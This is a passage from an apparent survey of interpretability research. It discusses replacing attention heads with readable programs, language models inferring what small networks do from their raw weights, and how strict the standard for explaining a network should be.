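The comparison with deleting heads weakens this conclusion. Deleting the same heads gave nearly the same test results until about half of them were gone in GPT-2 and about a third in TinyLlama. Many of these heads attend mostly to the first word and contribute little, so a program can replace them without explaining much. Each test also had only 200 questions, so the margin of error for a model that answers half of them correctly is about seven percentage points, enough to hide a small decline.

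A more sensitive measure is how well the model predicts the next word. On this measure, replacing heads with programs did better than deleting them at every level tested in GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-3B, but in TinyLlama only once about a quarter of the heads were replaced. Programs from the wrong category did much worse than deletion. The right programs therefore capture something the models use.

Even a program that fits well stands in for only part of an attention head. It predicts which tokens the head attends to, while the network's own weights determine what information the head takes from them. The program can also reach its prediction in a way the head can't. The programs could use spaCy, a software package that analyses grammar, so a program might use spaCy to find the subject of a verb. The head has to find the subject from the activity of earlier layers, and the program doesn't explain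 how it does that.

Many heads lack even a good surrogate. Hayes and colleagues report that a substantial share scored below 0.6, and that BERT, whose heads can also attend to later words, was the hardest model to describe.

### Asking a language model to read the weights

Newer language models can attempt the whole task without a special method. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small network that plays a video game. Without tools, it identified the game as Breakout with 99% confidence. It also found a fault in the weights of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, that made the model repeat itself. Editing 0.016% of the weights raised Qwen's score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%.

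In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) asked how much of an LLM's reading of network weights is guesswork. Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of small image networks, with no tools and no hint about the images. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, Claude named the dataset correctly and found that the output weights separate vehicles from animals. Ahmed then reordered the outputs, which doesn't affect how the network works. Claude found the same two groups in their new places, but named each output as if it were still in the usual order, so every pair of classes it interpreted was wrong. After Ahmed scrambled the weights, Claude still suggested CIFAR-10, with 45% confidence.

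The arithmetic was accurate, but the meanings came from Claude's knowledge of well-known datasets. As with a reasoning shortcut, a correct answer can rest on the wrong symbols. Ahmed ran most tests once, used a different model from Takehi and colleagues, and did not test editing. A successful edit is better evidence of understanding than a correct name, although a model could find a useful edit by trial and error.

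### How much must a program explain?

Hilton (2026) sets a much stricter standard in *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters published by the Alignment Research Center. Many of the networks receive a list of numbers and must give the position of the second-largest. Hilton counts an explanation as good if it lets someone calculate the network's accuracy from its weights at least as precisely as they could estimate it by running the network on random examples with the same amount of computation.

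The researchers can do this for a network with ten parameters, which compares two numbers. An idealised version built by hand shows how it works. After receiving x₀ and then x₁, its two hidden units hold

max(0, x₁ − x₀) and max(0, x₀ − x₁)

If the numbers are 3 and 5, the units hold 2 and 0. The first unit supports the answer "first position" and the second supports "second position", so the network correctly picks the 3. The trained network's weights are slightly out of balance. The researchers used these weights to calculate an error rate of about one in 13,000, which matches the measured rate.

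They also believe they more or less fully understand a network with 32 parameters, which handles three numbers with 98.5% accuracy. They have not managed this for one with 432 parameters, which handles ten numbers with 95.3% accuracy. Some of its 16 hidden units compute the largest number in the list with one position left out. This is a sensible way to find the second-largest number. For 4, 9 and 7, leaving out each number in turn gives 9, 7 and 9, and the result that differs is the second-largest. A hand-built network with 22 hidden units does this for all ten positions with 99% accuracy. The trained network has too few units to do the same, and the researchers could not work out how its other units make up for this.

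"Give the position of the second-largest number" is nevertheless a short, readable program that agrees with the trained network 95.3% of the time. It would pass Huang and colleagues' 90% threshold, but it doesn't show how the network finds the number or when the network fails. A high rate of agreement is therefore not enough to tell a faithful program from a surrogate. The programs Huang and colleagues recovered are more than surrogates because of how the team obtained them, but they may still leave up to one input in ten unexplained.

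Whether that matters depends partly on what the unexplained remainder contains. McCoy and colleagues accept that it could be noise, but they see good reasons to think that departures from exact symbols help networks combine strict rules with the looser statistical patterns of ordinary language. If so, a symbolic program would leave out part of what makes networks better than the symbolic systems they replaced.
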